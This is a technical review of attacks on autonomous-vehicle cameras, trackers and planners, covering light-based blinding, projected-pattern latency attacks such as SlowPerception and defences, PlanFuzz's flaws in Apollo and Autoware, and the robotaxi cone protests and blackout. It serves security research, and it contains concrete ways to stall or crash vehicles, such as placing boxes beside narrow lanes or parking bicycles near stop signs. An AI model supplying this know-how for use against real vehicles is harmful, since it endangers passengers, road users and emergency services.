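A vehicle's response depends on whether its software recognises that the camera has failed. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, sort accidental camera faults into those that produce no image and those that produce an altered one. They count a completely black or white picture as altered, because the camera still delivers a file. Software can detect a missing file with a timer, but it has to examine the content to detect a useless one.

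For an attack with light, three outcomes matter:

| Outcome | Example | Can the software recognise a fault? | What the vehicle probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable image | Frames that are black or white throughout | Often, from their brightness | Warns the driver and hands over, or makes a safe stop |
| Objects missing | A dark band across the road, a cone without contrast | Seldom, because the rest of the picture looks normal | Drives on as if nothing were there |
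| False content | Stripes on a sign, a traffic light in the wrong colour | Seldom, because the result looks like a normal detection | Acts on the false content |

An attack on availability can also affect integrity, because even crude blinding can make the software detect objects that aren't there. Kühr and colleagues report that when a laser blinded their camera, the software labelled a building as a train.

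Only the Wyze security camera clearly recognized a problem in the FLASH tests. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the 20 trials with other lights. This was a sensible response to a dark scene, but the camera had detected low visibility, not an attack. A car cannot identify the attack from brightness alone either, because a country road at night is also mostly black.

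Production cars have failed to recognise poor visibility without any attacker. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from an investigation by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to monitor the road. The crashes, one of them fatal, happened in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In those the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. The investigation is still open, and none of the crashes involved pulsed light, but they show that software can keep driving on camera images that are no longer reliable.

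In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to sort poor-visibility conditions into those where FSD recognises the problem and keeps driving, those where it recognises the problem and hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. It also asked how long each step takes, from the first obstruction to the alert and the handover. Recognising the problem helps only if the driver notices the warning in time, and in 2024 Tesla changed its alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime.

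A driverless vehicle has no human driver to take over when its cameras are blinded. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) suggests, without testing it, that a blinded vehicle might stop and be exposed to theft or tampering, depending on its programming. If so, attackers who want to immobilise a vehicle would prefer to cause an obvious fault, while those who want a crash would prefer a subtle one. A more sensitive check catches more of the subtle faults, but it also reacts more often to a low sun. In its letter, NHTSA asks about this trade-off, including what Tesla has done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

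A FLASH attack is easiest to detect in the camera's separate exposures, because merging them removes most of the evidence. Domeke and colleagues therefore propose checking each exposure against its expected brightness and leaving out any that does not fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, their filter rejected every corrupted exposure and no clean ones. The median error in the merged picture's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. These were favourable conditions, because the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures and did not test the filter in a commercial camera. Headlights that suddenly appear around a bend could also make a genuine exposure look wrong. The unoptimised prototype added about 109 milliseconds per picture, which would delay the camera's output by more than two frames in a system that runs 20 times a second.

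## Projected patterns that slow object tracking

Researchers have tried to delay a vehicle's perception by projecting patterns of light onto nearby surfaces. The patterns make the camera's detector propose many phantom objects. The software then takes so long to sort and track them that the planner works from an outdated view of the road.

This latency attack violates component availability, as pulsed light can, but leaves the camera images usable. It slows two later processing steps whose workload depends on what the images contain.

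### Removing duplicate boxes

Most camera detectors propose thousands of boxes for each image, and a single car may have dozens around it that differ by a few pixels. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these to one box per object. It discards boxes with low confidence and sorts the rest by confidence. It then keeps the top box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box until none are left. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

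If few boxes overlap, NMS deletes almost nothing and has to compare nearly every pair. For *N* boxes, that is up to

*N* × (*N* − 1) / 2

comparisons, a number that grows with *N*². A hundred boxes need at most 4,950 comparisons, but 10,000 boxes can need about 50 million. The neural network that proposes the boxes does roughly the same amount of calculation for every image, so an attacker who wants to slow the detector has to raise the number of boxes that reach NMS.

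### Matching detections to stored tracks

The tracker's workload also depends on the scene. In each frame, the tracker has to match new detections to stored tracks. With *K* detections and *M* stored tracks, this requires *K* × *M* comparisons. Finding the best assignment can take much longer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, gives a rough upper limit that grows with the cube of *K* or *M*, whichever is larger. Doubling the number of stored tracks could therefore multiply the work by eight.

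Trackers also keep a track for some time after its object disappears, so work builds up across frames. Suppose a detector reports at most 300 objects per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames. If every frame contains 300 phantom objects that match none of the earlier ones, the tracker could store 9,000 tracks. The tracker's workload can therefore be much larger than the limit on detections per frame suggests.

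### From slow detectors to slow trackers

Early latency attacks targeted non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira et al., 2023) adds a pattern to the image that creates many phantom boxes but preserves the real detections. *Overload* (2023) reported that its attack made a detector take ten times as long to process an image on an Nvidia NX, a small embedded computer. Both attacks altered image files. An attacker on the road cannot change some parts of the camera's view, such as the sky.

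Delay also grows more slowly than the number of phantom boxes. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, describes an attack called Groundswell. Its most aggressive version raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, according to figures that Gu, Gao and colleagues take from the paper's tables. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 centimetres in the extra time. The detector also lost 82% of its original detections, so the attack damaged integrity more than availability.

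In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, and concluded that they have very limited effects in realistic conditions. Gu, Gao and colleagues explain that patterns made for one version or size of the YOLO detector did not work on another. The detectors also limit how many boxes they pass to NMS, to 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. A graphics processor can compare that many boxes within a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds, but on an ordinary processor YOLOv5 could still take two seconds. The researchers inferred these times from separate measurements of NMS and the limits on boxes, and did not time every attack on every device.

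*SlowTrack* (2023) targeted the tracker instead. It made phantom objects appear and disappear in different regions of the image, so that the tracker stored many more objects than the detector reported in any one frame. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, the attack made tracking take 454 times as long on average, but the whole perception system only 28 times as long. In simulation, the vehicle crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowTrack still worked by altering the digital image.

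The difference between 454 and 28 shows how the rest of the system dilutes a delay in one component. If a component normally accounts for a share *f* of the total processing time and an attack slows it by a factor *A*, the total time increases by a factor of

1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

The two averages would fit this formula if tracking normally took about 6% of the time. Gu, Gao and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out when a system misses its deadline. If processing normally takes a time *T* and the deadline is *D*, the attack has to slow the component by more than

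1 + (*D* / *T* − 1) / *f*

For example, suppose perception normally takes 20 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for tracking, and the deadline is 50 milliseconds. Tracking would have to take more than 31 times its normal time before a result is late. The formula assumes that the components run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them.

### Phantom objects that never reach the planner

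In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), most of whom had also worked on SlowTrack, replaced the digital changes with projected light. They noted that a projector on the road can reach only part of the scene, which limits how many phantom objects it can create. SlowTrack's strategy would leave most of that area unused at any moment, because it divides the area into regions and uses them in turn.

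SlowPerception always uses the whole projected area and changes the shape of the phantom boxes. One pattern produces wide boxes, and another produces tall ones in the same place. The tracker cannot match a tall box to a wide box's track, so it starts a new track and keeps the old one in case the object returns. The projector cycles through the patterns and repeats each one before the tracker deletes the tracks from its last appearance. The number of stored tracks grows without any increase in the number of phantom objects per frame.

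The changing patterns also keep most phantom objects from reaching the planner. A tracker may store an object after one or two detections, but it outputs only confirmed objects, and few phantoms last long enough to be confirmed. In a digital test, the tracker output an average of 3.9 objects under SlowPerception and 13.2 under SlowTrack's strategy, although each attack caused a delay of just over three seconds.

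If the tracker reports dozens of phantoms on the road, the planner will probably brake, and the car may stop before the delay can cause a crash. The attack would then immobilise the vehicle through a wrong output. If the tracker does not report the phantoms, nothing prompts the planner to slow the car, and it keeps going until information about the real hazard arrives. Ma and colleagues wanted the second outcome. An attacker who only wants to block a road might do better with phantoms that the tracker reports.

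The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the detector's internals but only roughly how the tracker works. They trained a small neural network to predict how colours change when projected onto a surface, and optimised each pattern over many simulated views, as in attacks on stop signs. The patterns are not specific to one location, so the attacker can prepare them in advance.

### Tests in a parking area

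Ma and colleagues projected the patterns in two parts of a parking area, one where cars make a U-turn and one where they turn left. The second was about twice as bright. They filmed each scene from the viewpoint of a passing car, then ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on three desktop-class computers with separate graphics cards. The projector cost only about $500. The experiment did not include a self-driving vehicle or a computer designed for one.

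The table gives each tracker's average processing time per frame across both locations and all three computers. The last column gives the result for SlowTrack, which the researchers adapted for projection.

| Tracker | Tracks stored under SlowPerception | Time under SlowPerception | Time under projected SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | about 1,450 | 0.94 s | 0.19 s |
| SORT | about 1,850 | 1.48 s | 0.10 s |
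| BoostTrack+ | about 2,450 | 4.69 s | 0.55 s |

The paper gives an overall average of 2.5 seconds, although the 18 individual results in its table average about 2.4. Tracking accounted for 99% of the time, and NMS took about two milliseconds. Without BoostTrack+, which also calculates a visual description of each detection, the average would be 1.2 seconds. That is still far longer than the unattacked systems took in the paper's digital tests, where most took less than 0.07 seconds and the slowest took 0.12.

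The attack may not work well against an unknown detector. Patterns made for YOLOv5 had almost no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4 in digital tests. Ma and colleagues then optimised patterns against several detectors at once and reported that the attack worked in a black-box setting. However, these patterns slowed only detectors they had been optimised against. YOLOv3, the only detector left out of such a group, still took just 0.025 seconds. The results therefore show only that one set of patterns can work on several known detectors.

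The available surface also limits the attack. A pattern creates phantom objects only in and around the area it covers, and the delay falls disproportionately as that area shrinks. Projected patterns are harder to see in bright surroundings. Ma and colleagues suggest mounting the projector on a nearby car or a drone, but they did not test either.

A second team, Muller, Song and colleagues, also used projected light in an attack called DetStorm, which they introduced in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds and, in some cases, a 500% increase in detected objects. Gu, Gao and colleagues give the average increase as 506%. They list DetStorm's timings as measured on deployment hardware, so the timings add to the evidence that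 projected light can cause long delays, but they do not list a closed-loop test.

### How far the car travels during the delay

A car at 35 miles per hour covers about 15.6 metres per second. The distance it travels before the planner receives a result is its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Delay | Source of the figure | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | SlowPerception, overall average | 39 m |
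| 0.94 s | SlowPerception with OC-SORT | 15 m |
| 0.3 s | Approximate average for the earlier attacks when projected | 4.7 m |

The car then needs another 36 metres to brake to a stop at a gentle deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the camera therefore has to record a stop sign at least 41 metres before the stopping point. With 0.94 seconds, the distance is 51 metres, and with 2.5 seconds it is 75. If the detector first recognises signs at about 45 metres, the car would have enough room to stop only with the shortest delay.

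A slow perception system also produces fewer results per second. If the vehicle processes one frame at a time and each takes 0.94 seconds, a tracker that needs four detections to confirm a sign takes almost four seconds. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels about 42 metres in that time. A delay of less than a second per frame could therefore be dangerous even at fairly low speeds, unless the tracker's threshold is set in seconds rather than frames.

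Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the delay in two simulated scenarios. In one, a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo software had to react to another vehicle that moved into its lane. In the other, a vehicle on the platform that Shen and colleagues built had to stop at a stop sign. The researchers used three speeds, with ten runs at each, and delayed perception by the average time they had measured for OC-SORT.

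| Scenario and outcome | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, collision | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, violation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The vehicle crashed or ran the stop sign in 58 of the 60 runs (97%). Gu, Gao and colleagues call this a collision rate, but half of the runs tested only whether the vehicle stopped at the sign. *SlowPerception* states in its text that both earlier attacks failed every time, but its results table shows that the vehicle ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with SlowTrack's delay at 35 miles per hour.

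These simulations show that a delay of about a second can make driving software fail, but they are weaker evidence that a projector would cause the failure. The researchers chose the fastest of the three trackers, which makes the result more convincing. However, they took the delay from desktop computers and parking-area videos and injected it into the simulator, so the simulated vehicle did not have to process the projected patterns as it drove. A real projector would have to keep its pattern in view of a car travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The stop-sign simulation was set on a sunny day, when projected light is hardest to see.

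As described, the simulations also left out the few phantom objects that the tracker might still report, and a real planner might have braked for one of them. The vehicle might also detect the delay, because software can compare an image's timestamp with the time its result arrives. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that responding to such a delay with a safe stop would cause a loss of availability instead of a collision.

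### Detectors without suppression

Some newer detectors do not need NMS because they learn to propose one box per object. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents latency attacks. They ran three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer that can be installed in a vehicle or robot. Their attack changes the digital image between the camera and the detector, so the experiment does not show that the attack can be carried out physically.

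The attack spreads phantom objects across the image because objects close together might end up in a single track. These phantom objects created extra work for the tracker. The detectors evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes in every frame (8,400 in the two YOLO models and 300 in RT-DETR), and their processing time stayed within 1% of normal.

With ByteTrack, a common tracker, attacks within the standard limit for digital attacks had a modest effect. This limit allows each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 8 out of 255 levels, which is normally too little for a person to notice. Total processing time rose by a factor of 1.47 with YOLOv10, 1.18 with YOLO26 and 1.09 with RT-DETR. The system always met its deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame at 30 frames per second.

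Severe delays appeared only when the researchers raised the limit to 32 levels. YOLOv10 with ByteTrack became 6.9 times slower and missed 62% of its deadlines. With OC-SORT, it became 13.5 times slower and missed all of them. Even then, 99% of frames took no more than 109 milliseconds, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels 1.7 metres. Missing all of these deadlines is much less serious than a delay of one or two seconds, although delays can build up if frames wait in a queue.

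The limits on pixel changes are meant to keep a digital attack invisible, and projected patterns do not have to meet them. A projector can change colours by much more than 32 levels, but only on part of the scene. TrackFlood's attacker can change almost the whole image and knows exactly which pixel values the detector will receive. TrackFlood's modest results therefore do not disprove SlowPerception, which produced far more stored tracks.

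Gu, Gao and colleagues, in their work on a defence called TrackShield, report measurements of SlowTrack that allow a closer comparison. On the Jetson, SlowTrack increased the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,678, and ByteTrack took 140 milliseconds per frame. In the SlowPerception tests, the SORT tracker stored only slightly more tracks but took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on more powerful desktop machines. The two experiments differ in tracker, detector and number of detections, so their times are not directly comparable. Still, the more powerful machines took about ten times as long, which suggests that much of a reported delay can depend on how efficiently the tracker is programmed. The number of phantom objects alone is not enough to predict the delay in a commercial vehicle.

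Many of the phantom objects that TrackFlood added were chairs, umbrellas and other things that a driving system could ignore. A system that discards these before tracking avoids some of the extra work. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues did not test an attack that added only cars, pedestrians and other relevant objects.

### Limiting the tracker's workload

One possible defence is to filter the image before detection. Ma and colleagues tried four types of filter, and some, such as blurring, reduced the number of stored tracks to about 500. When they optimised the attack with the filter in place, the number rose almost to its previous level. Stronger filtering could stop the adapted attack, but it made the detector much less accurate on ordinary images.

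Another option is to train the detector to ignore phantom objects. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that this training, as described in *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Jetson computer. It protects only the detector, so it helps the tracker only insofar as fewer phantoms reach it.

A cap on the number of detections limits the work without the system having to recognise an attack. By default, common YOLO software keeps at most 300 detections after NMS, which limits what the tracker receives in each frame. NMS has already made its comparisons by then, so a cap has to come before NMS to limit the time it takes.

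Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues placed a cap between the detector and the tracker. It passes on up to a fixed number of detections per frame, choosing those with the highest confidence. The table shows how the cap affected ByteTrack systems under the attack at the standard limit. The third column gives the share of detections that the cap passes on without an attack.

| Detector | Maximum per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
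|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No cap | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | No cap | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

Capping detections was not worthwhile in this test. The strictest cap on RT-DETR discarded 58% of the ordinary detections to remove an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. A cap makes more sense against an attack that adds many more detections, but the table covers only the weaker attack.

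The share of detections kept is also only a rough guide to safety. On the same images, RT-DETR reported about 23 objects per frame and YOLO26 only 6, so some of RT-DETR's discarded detections may have been mistakes or irrelevant objects. But the cap could also discard a pedestrian and keep ten parked cars. An attacker who knows about the cap could try to give the phantoms higher confidence than the real objects. The tracker would then stay fast but follow phantoms instead of real objects, so the attack would affect integrity rather than availability.

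The researchers also tried a separate cap for each region, so that phantoms across the image could not use up a single shared limit. A cap of three detections per region kept 88% of YOLO26's ordinary detections but only 33% of RT-DETR's. Neither type of cap limits how long tracks remain in memory, so with 10 new detections per frame and storage for 30 frames, the tracker could still accumulate about 300 tracks.

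The TrackShield defense works inside the tracker, where it limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step and removes stored tracks that look like phantoms. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, it reduced tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 to about 6 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. The limits alone reduced tracking time to about 13 milliseconds. TrackShield adds about one millisecond to each frame and does not restore the tracker's accuracy during an attack.

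The protection also depends on what the tracker does before matching. In a test with a tracker that first calculates a visual description of every detection, tracking still took 10.94 seconds per frame, and calculating the descriptions took 10.85 seconds of that. A cap placed before the tracker would also limit this work. TrackFlood, TrackShield and the survey share several authors, and other teams have yet to confirm how well the two caps work against an attacker who adapts to them.

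### What processing time can reveal

NMS takes longer when there are more candidate boxes, so an attacker can also use its running time to detect changes in their number. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe how Biton and colleagues used this in 2023 to improve black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the detector's internal scores. The attacker can submit slightly different images and measure how long each takes. A change in time can show that the number of candidate boxes has changed, even if the final detections look the same, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change to the image.

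This is a loss of confidentiality, and the attacker can cause it without slowing the system down. The attacker must measure the processing time precisely and repeat the test many times. This would be difficult from the roadside, but someone with a copy of the same software could use the timing to prepare a pattern and then take it to the road.

Biton and colleagues explored a version of NMS that takes the same time for every image. In principle, this closes the leak and prevents an attacker from slowing NMS with extra boxes, but every image then takes as long as the most crowded one the system allows. Detectors without NMS avoid most of this problem because their running time is nearly constant, but the tracker's running time still depends on how many objects they report.

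## Roadside objects that make a vehicle stop

A self-driving vehicle can get stuck even when its perception system correctly detects everything around it, because the planner's rules can be so cautious that the vehicle stops for objects that are not in the way. Anyone who knows these rules can exploit them by leaving ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or bicycles, beside the road.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first systematic search for such flaws, which they call semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its users. This kind is "semantic" because the software keeps running normally but makes a bad driving decision. Perception keeps both its integrity and its availability, but the planner's output is wrong, and the vehicle stops much as it would for a phantom obstacle.

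### Defining a needless stop

Planning usually has three levels. Route planning chooses the roads, behavioural planning decides on manoeuvres such as stopping or changing lanes, and local planning works out the exact path. Wan and colleagues looked for flaws in behavioural planning, for which industrial systems at the time generally used hand-written rules. They counted it as a failure if the vehicle stopped, either suddenly or permanently, or if it gave up a manoeuvre that its route required, such as a turn or a lane change.

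A vehicle should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, so a program that searches for needless stops needs a definition of "needless", which is harder to write than a definition of a collision. The researchers used rules they call planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets limits on where the surrounding objects are and how they move, and states what the vehicle should do while the objects stay within those limits. The limits come from ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

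For a vehicle that is following its lane, the invariant is roughly this:

The vehicle does not stop if every static object is outside its lane, every pedestrian is off the road and not heading toward it, and every other vehicle is either behind it or not about to enter its lane.

If an arrangement of objects meets all these conditions and the planner stops anyway, the stop is needless.

### How the search tool finds one

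The researchers' tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs to find some that make it misbehave. It starts from a recorded moment in a simulated drive and repeats four steps:

1. It adds objects to the scene at random.
2. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's limits to the nearest position that respects them.
3. It runs the planner and checks whether the vehicle stops or abandons its manoeuvre.
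4. If not, it measures how close the planner came to doing so, keeps the arrangements that came closest, and varies and combines them for the next round.

The fourth step guides the search by measuring how close each arrangement of objects comes to causing a stop. For example, if the planner stops when it has less than 2.11 metres of free width, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.6, although the vehicle drives on in both cases. PlanFuzz measures this closeness using the comparisons in the planner's code, so it needs the source code, but someone who already knows of a flaw can exploit it with only the objects.

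PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact type, size and position of every object, so perception errors cannot have caused any of the stops it found.

On average, the tool took 46 seconds to find each flaw from a suitable starting point. Without the measure of closeness, it took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

### Nine flaws in two driving systems

Wan and colleagues tested the planners in three open-source driving software releases, Baidu's Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14, using 40 recorded drives that covered eight driving situations. They found nine flaws and checked each by hand. The seven in Apollo were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

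| System | Manoeuvre | Objects that trigger the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A vehicle close behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Using the opposite lane to pass an obstruction | A vehicle or object in front of the obstruction | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Using the opposite lane to pass an obstruction | A static object off the road | Permanent stop |
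| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with stop signs | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
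| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles driving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The stop-sign flaw comes from Apollo's rule for four-way stops, which makes the vehicle wait for the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. Apollo treats any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting to cross. Even a wide lane of 3.6 metres extends only 1.8 metres from its centre, so a bicycle parked 3 metres outside the lane can still count. Because the parked bicycle never leaves, the vehicle keeps waiting. Apollo has time limits that should end such a wait, but two bicycles were enough to defeat them.

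The lane-change flaw has a similar cause. Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as blocking the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide and centred in its own lane comes within 2.45 metres of the next lane's centre. An attacker can therefore stop the victim from changing lanes by driving close behind it. The victim then has to find another route, and the attacker can follow it there.

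### From two boxes to a permanent stop

The first flaw in the table shows how a correctly detected object can become a blocked road. Apollo starts with the full width of the lane and checks for static objects on either side. It keeps a safety buffer of 0.4 metres from each object, even if the object is outside the lane. If the buffer extends into the lane, Apollo subtracts the overlap from the free width. With one object on each side, the free width is

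*L* − 2 × (*b* − *g*)

where *L* is the width of the lane, *b* the buffer and *g* the gap between each object and the edge of the lane. The formula applies as long as *g* is smaller than *b*.

The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If a cardboard box sits right at each edge, *g* is zero and the free width is 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default vehicle is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner classifies the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle has no other lane to use, so the planner makes it stop. Because the boxes don't move, the planner gets the same result each time it repeats the calculation.

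The lane stays empty, and a car driving down the middle would pass each box with about 30 centimetres to spare. Many drivers would slow down for a gap that tight, but few would wait indefinitely.

Apollo's version of the flaw requires a narrow road. A single box would not stop the vehicle, because it would leave 2.3 metres, which is enough room to pass. Two boxes would not stop it either if they were more than about 10 centimetres outside a 2.7-metre lane, or if the lane were at least 2.91 metres wide.

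Autoware keeps a much larger distance of 1.2 metres from every obstacle. Wan and colleagues calculate that objects on both sides can therefore block a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide, where a car 2.11 metres wide would have only about 1.1 metres of space on each side. If the lane is 2.7 metres wide, the objects could be more than 80 centimetres outside it and still stop the vehicle.

### Simulated halts and real sensor data

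To test whether the flaws would affect a complete vehicle, the researchers reproduced three of them in a simulator: Autoware's stop for roadside objects, Apollo's wait for parked bicycles, and Apollo's abandoned lane change. They ran each test more than ten times, with the whole driving system, including perception and control, operating in closed loop. In the Autoware test, the vehicle began to slow down as soon as it detected the boxes and stopped about 10 metres before them. It had not moved half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would.

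They also tested Autoware's flaw with real sensor data. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, placed a cardboard box on one side and a rubbish bin on the other, and drove a Lincoln MKZ with a roof-mounted LiDAR along the lane. They then ran the recordings through Autoware's detection, tracking and planning software. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop.

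This is direct evidence that correct perception of real objects can lead to a needless stop. It is weaker evidence than a closed-loop road test because a person drove for safety reasons, so the decision to stop had no effect on the car. The researchers did not test the other eight flaws with real sensor data.

### Why the caution is hard to remove

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake, in how Apollo checks whether something blocks its view before it uses the opposite lane. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overcautious safety margins or overcautious guesses about what other road users will do. Developers can patch the mistake, but a smaller safety margin might cause collisions. The researchers suggest adjusting the margin to the vehicle's speed, since a slow vehicle can safely pass closer to an object, but they did not build or test such a planner.

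It is not known whether commercial robotaxis have the same flaws. The tests covered only Baidu's open-source software, not its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Wan and colleagues point to a passenger's video in which a Waymo robotaxi got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The in-car display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner, but Waymo published no cause. The car sent remote staff two requests for help, which made matters worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes until a roadside team arrived.

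A neural network planner would not have a fixed buffer in its code, but it could still learn to be too cautious. The researchers expect that PlanFuzz could be adapted to search such planners as well.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, members of the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis run by Waymo and General Motors' Cruise in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. They were protesting against the expansion of both commercial services, on which the California Public Utilities Commission was about to vote. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, attributes dozens of such incidents to the group over a few months.

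A reporter for the local news site Mission Local (2023) watched the group stop three cars on the evening of 8 July. The activists tried to choose empty cars, but the windows were dark, and a passenger in one Waymo shouted at them. The group said it had stopped about ten cars on its busiest night that week, some more than once.

A car with a cone on its bonnet switched on its hazard lights and, according to KQED, stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. SFist (2023), describing KPIX television footage, reports that the cars stayed disabled until a technician arrived. The activists told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten minutes. None of these reports gives measured recovery times or shows whether a passer-by could have restarted a car just by lifting off the cone.

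The companies did not explain why the cones worked. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the group misunderstood how the cars operate and called the protest vandalism. Cruise said the protest had little impact on its fleet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The cars may have stopped because they detected an obstacle directly ahead, detected a blocked sensor, or followed a rule about objects touching the vehicle. Their perception could have been correct in any of these cases.

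The protests resemble the attacks that Wan and colleagues describe, because a cheap, familiar object disables the vehicle without damaging it. But those attacks use harmless objects off the driving path, while the protesters put a cone on the bonnet. Most human drivers would also stop for that, then get out and remove it, so the stop was not needless by the definition used for PlanFuzz. The vehicle's weakness was that it could not recover until someone came to help. Ziwen Wan, the lead researcher on *Too Afraid to Drive*, told NPR that driving software can fail to drive normally because its developers make it as cautious as possible, but his findings were not based specifically on Waymo or Cruise.

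Activists have to find each car and place a cone on it by hand, whereas roadside objects could stop every passing vehicle with the same flaw.

Driverless cars were already obstructing emergency services without interference from activists. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which the cars got in the way of rescue operations, according to KQED. Some cars blocked fire station driveways or failed to move, and others drove over hoses or through emergency tape.

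### The San Francisco blackout

Two later events show how much harm many robotaxis can cause by stopping at once. Published accounts do not suggest that an attack, on perception or otherwise, caused either event.

The first began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. The most detailed account of what happened to the robotaxis is a formal statement that Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission in January, but Waymo is also the company under scrutiny.

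Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours of the blackout. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

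Waits can become long even when requests arrive only slightly faster than remote staff can answer them. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. The growth eventually slows, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it had for its fleet.

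Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total, and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as by dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest.

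The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is inconsistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told the regulator that emergency workers had moved two cars by hand. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at a city hearing in March that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance for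 these vehicles".

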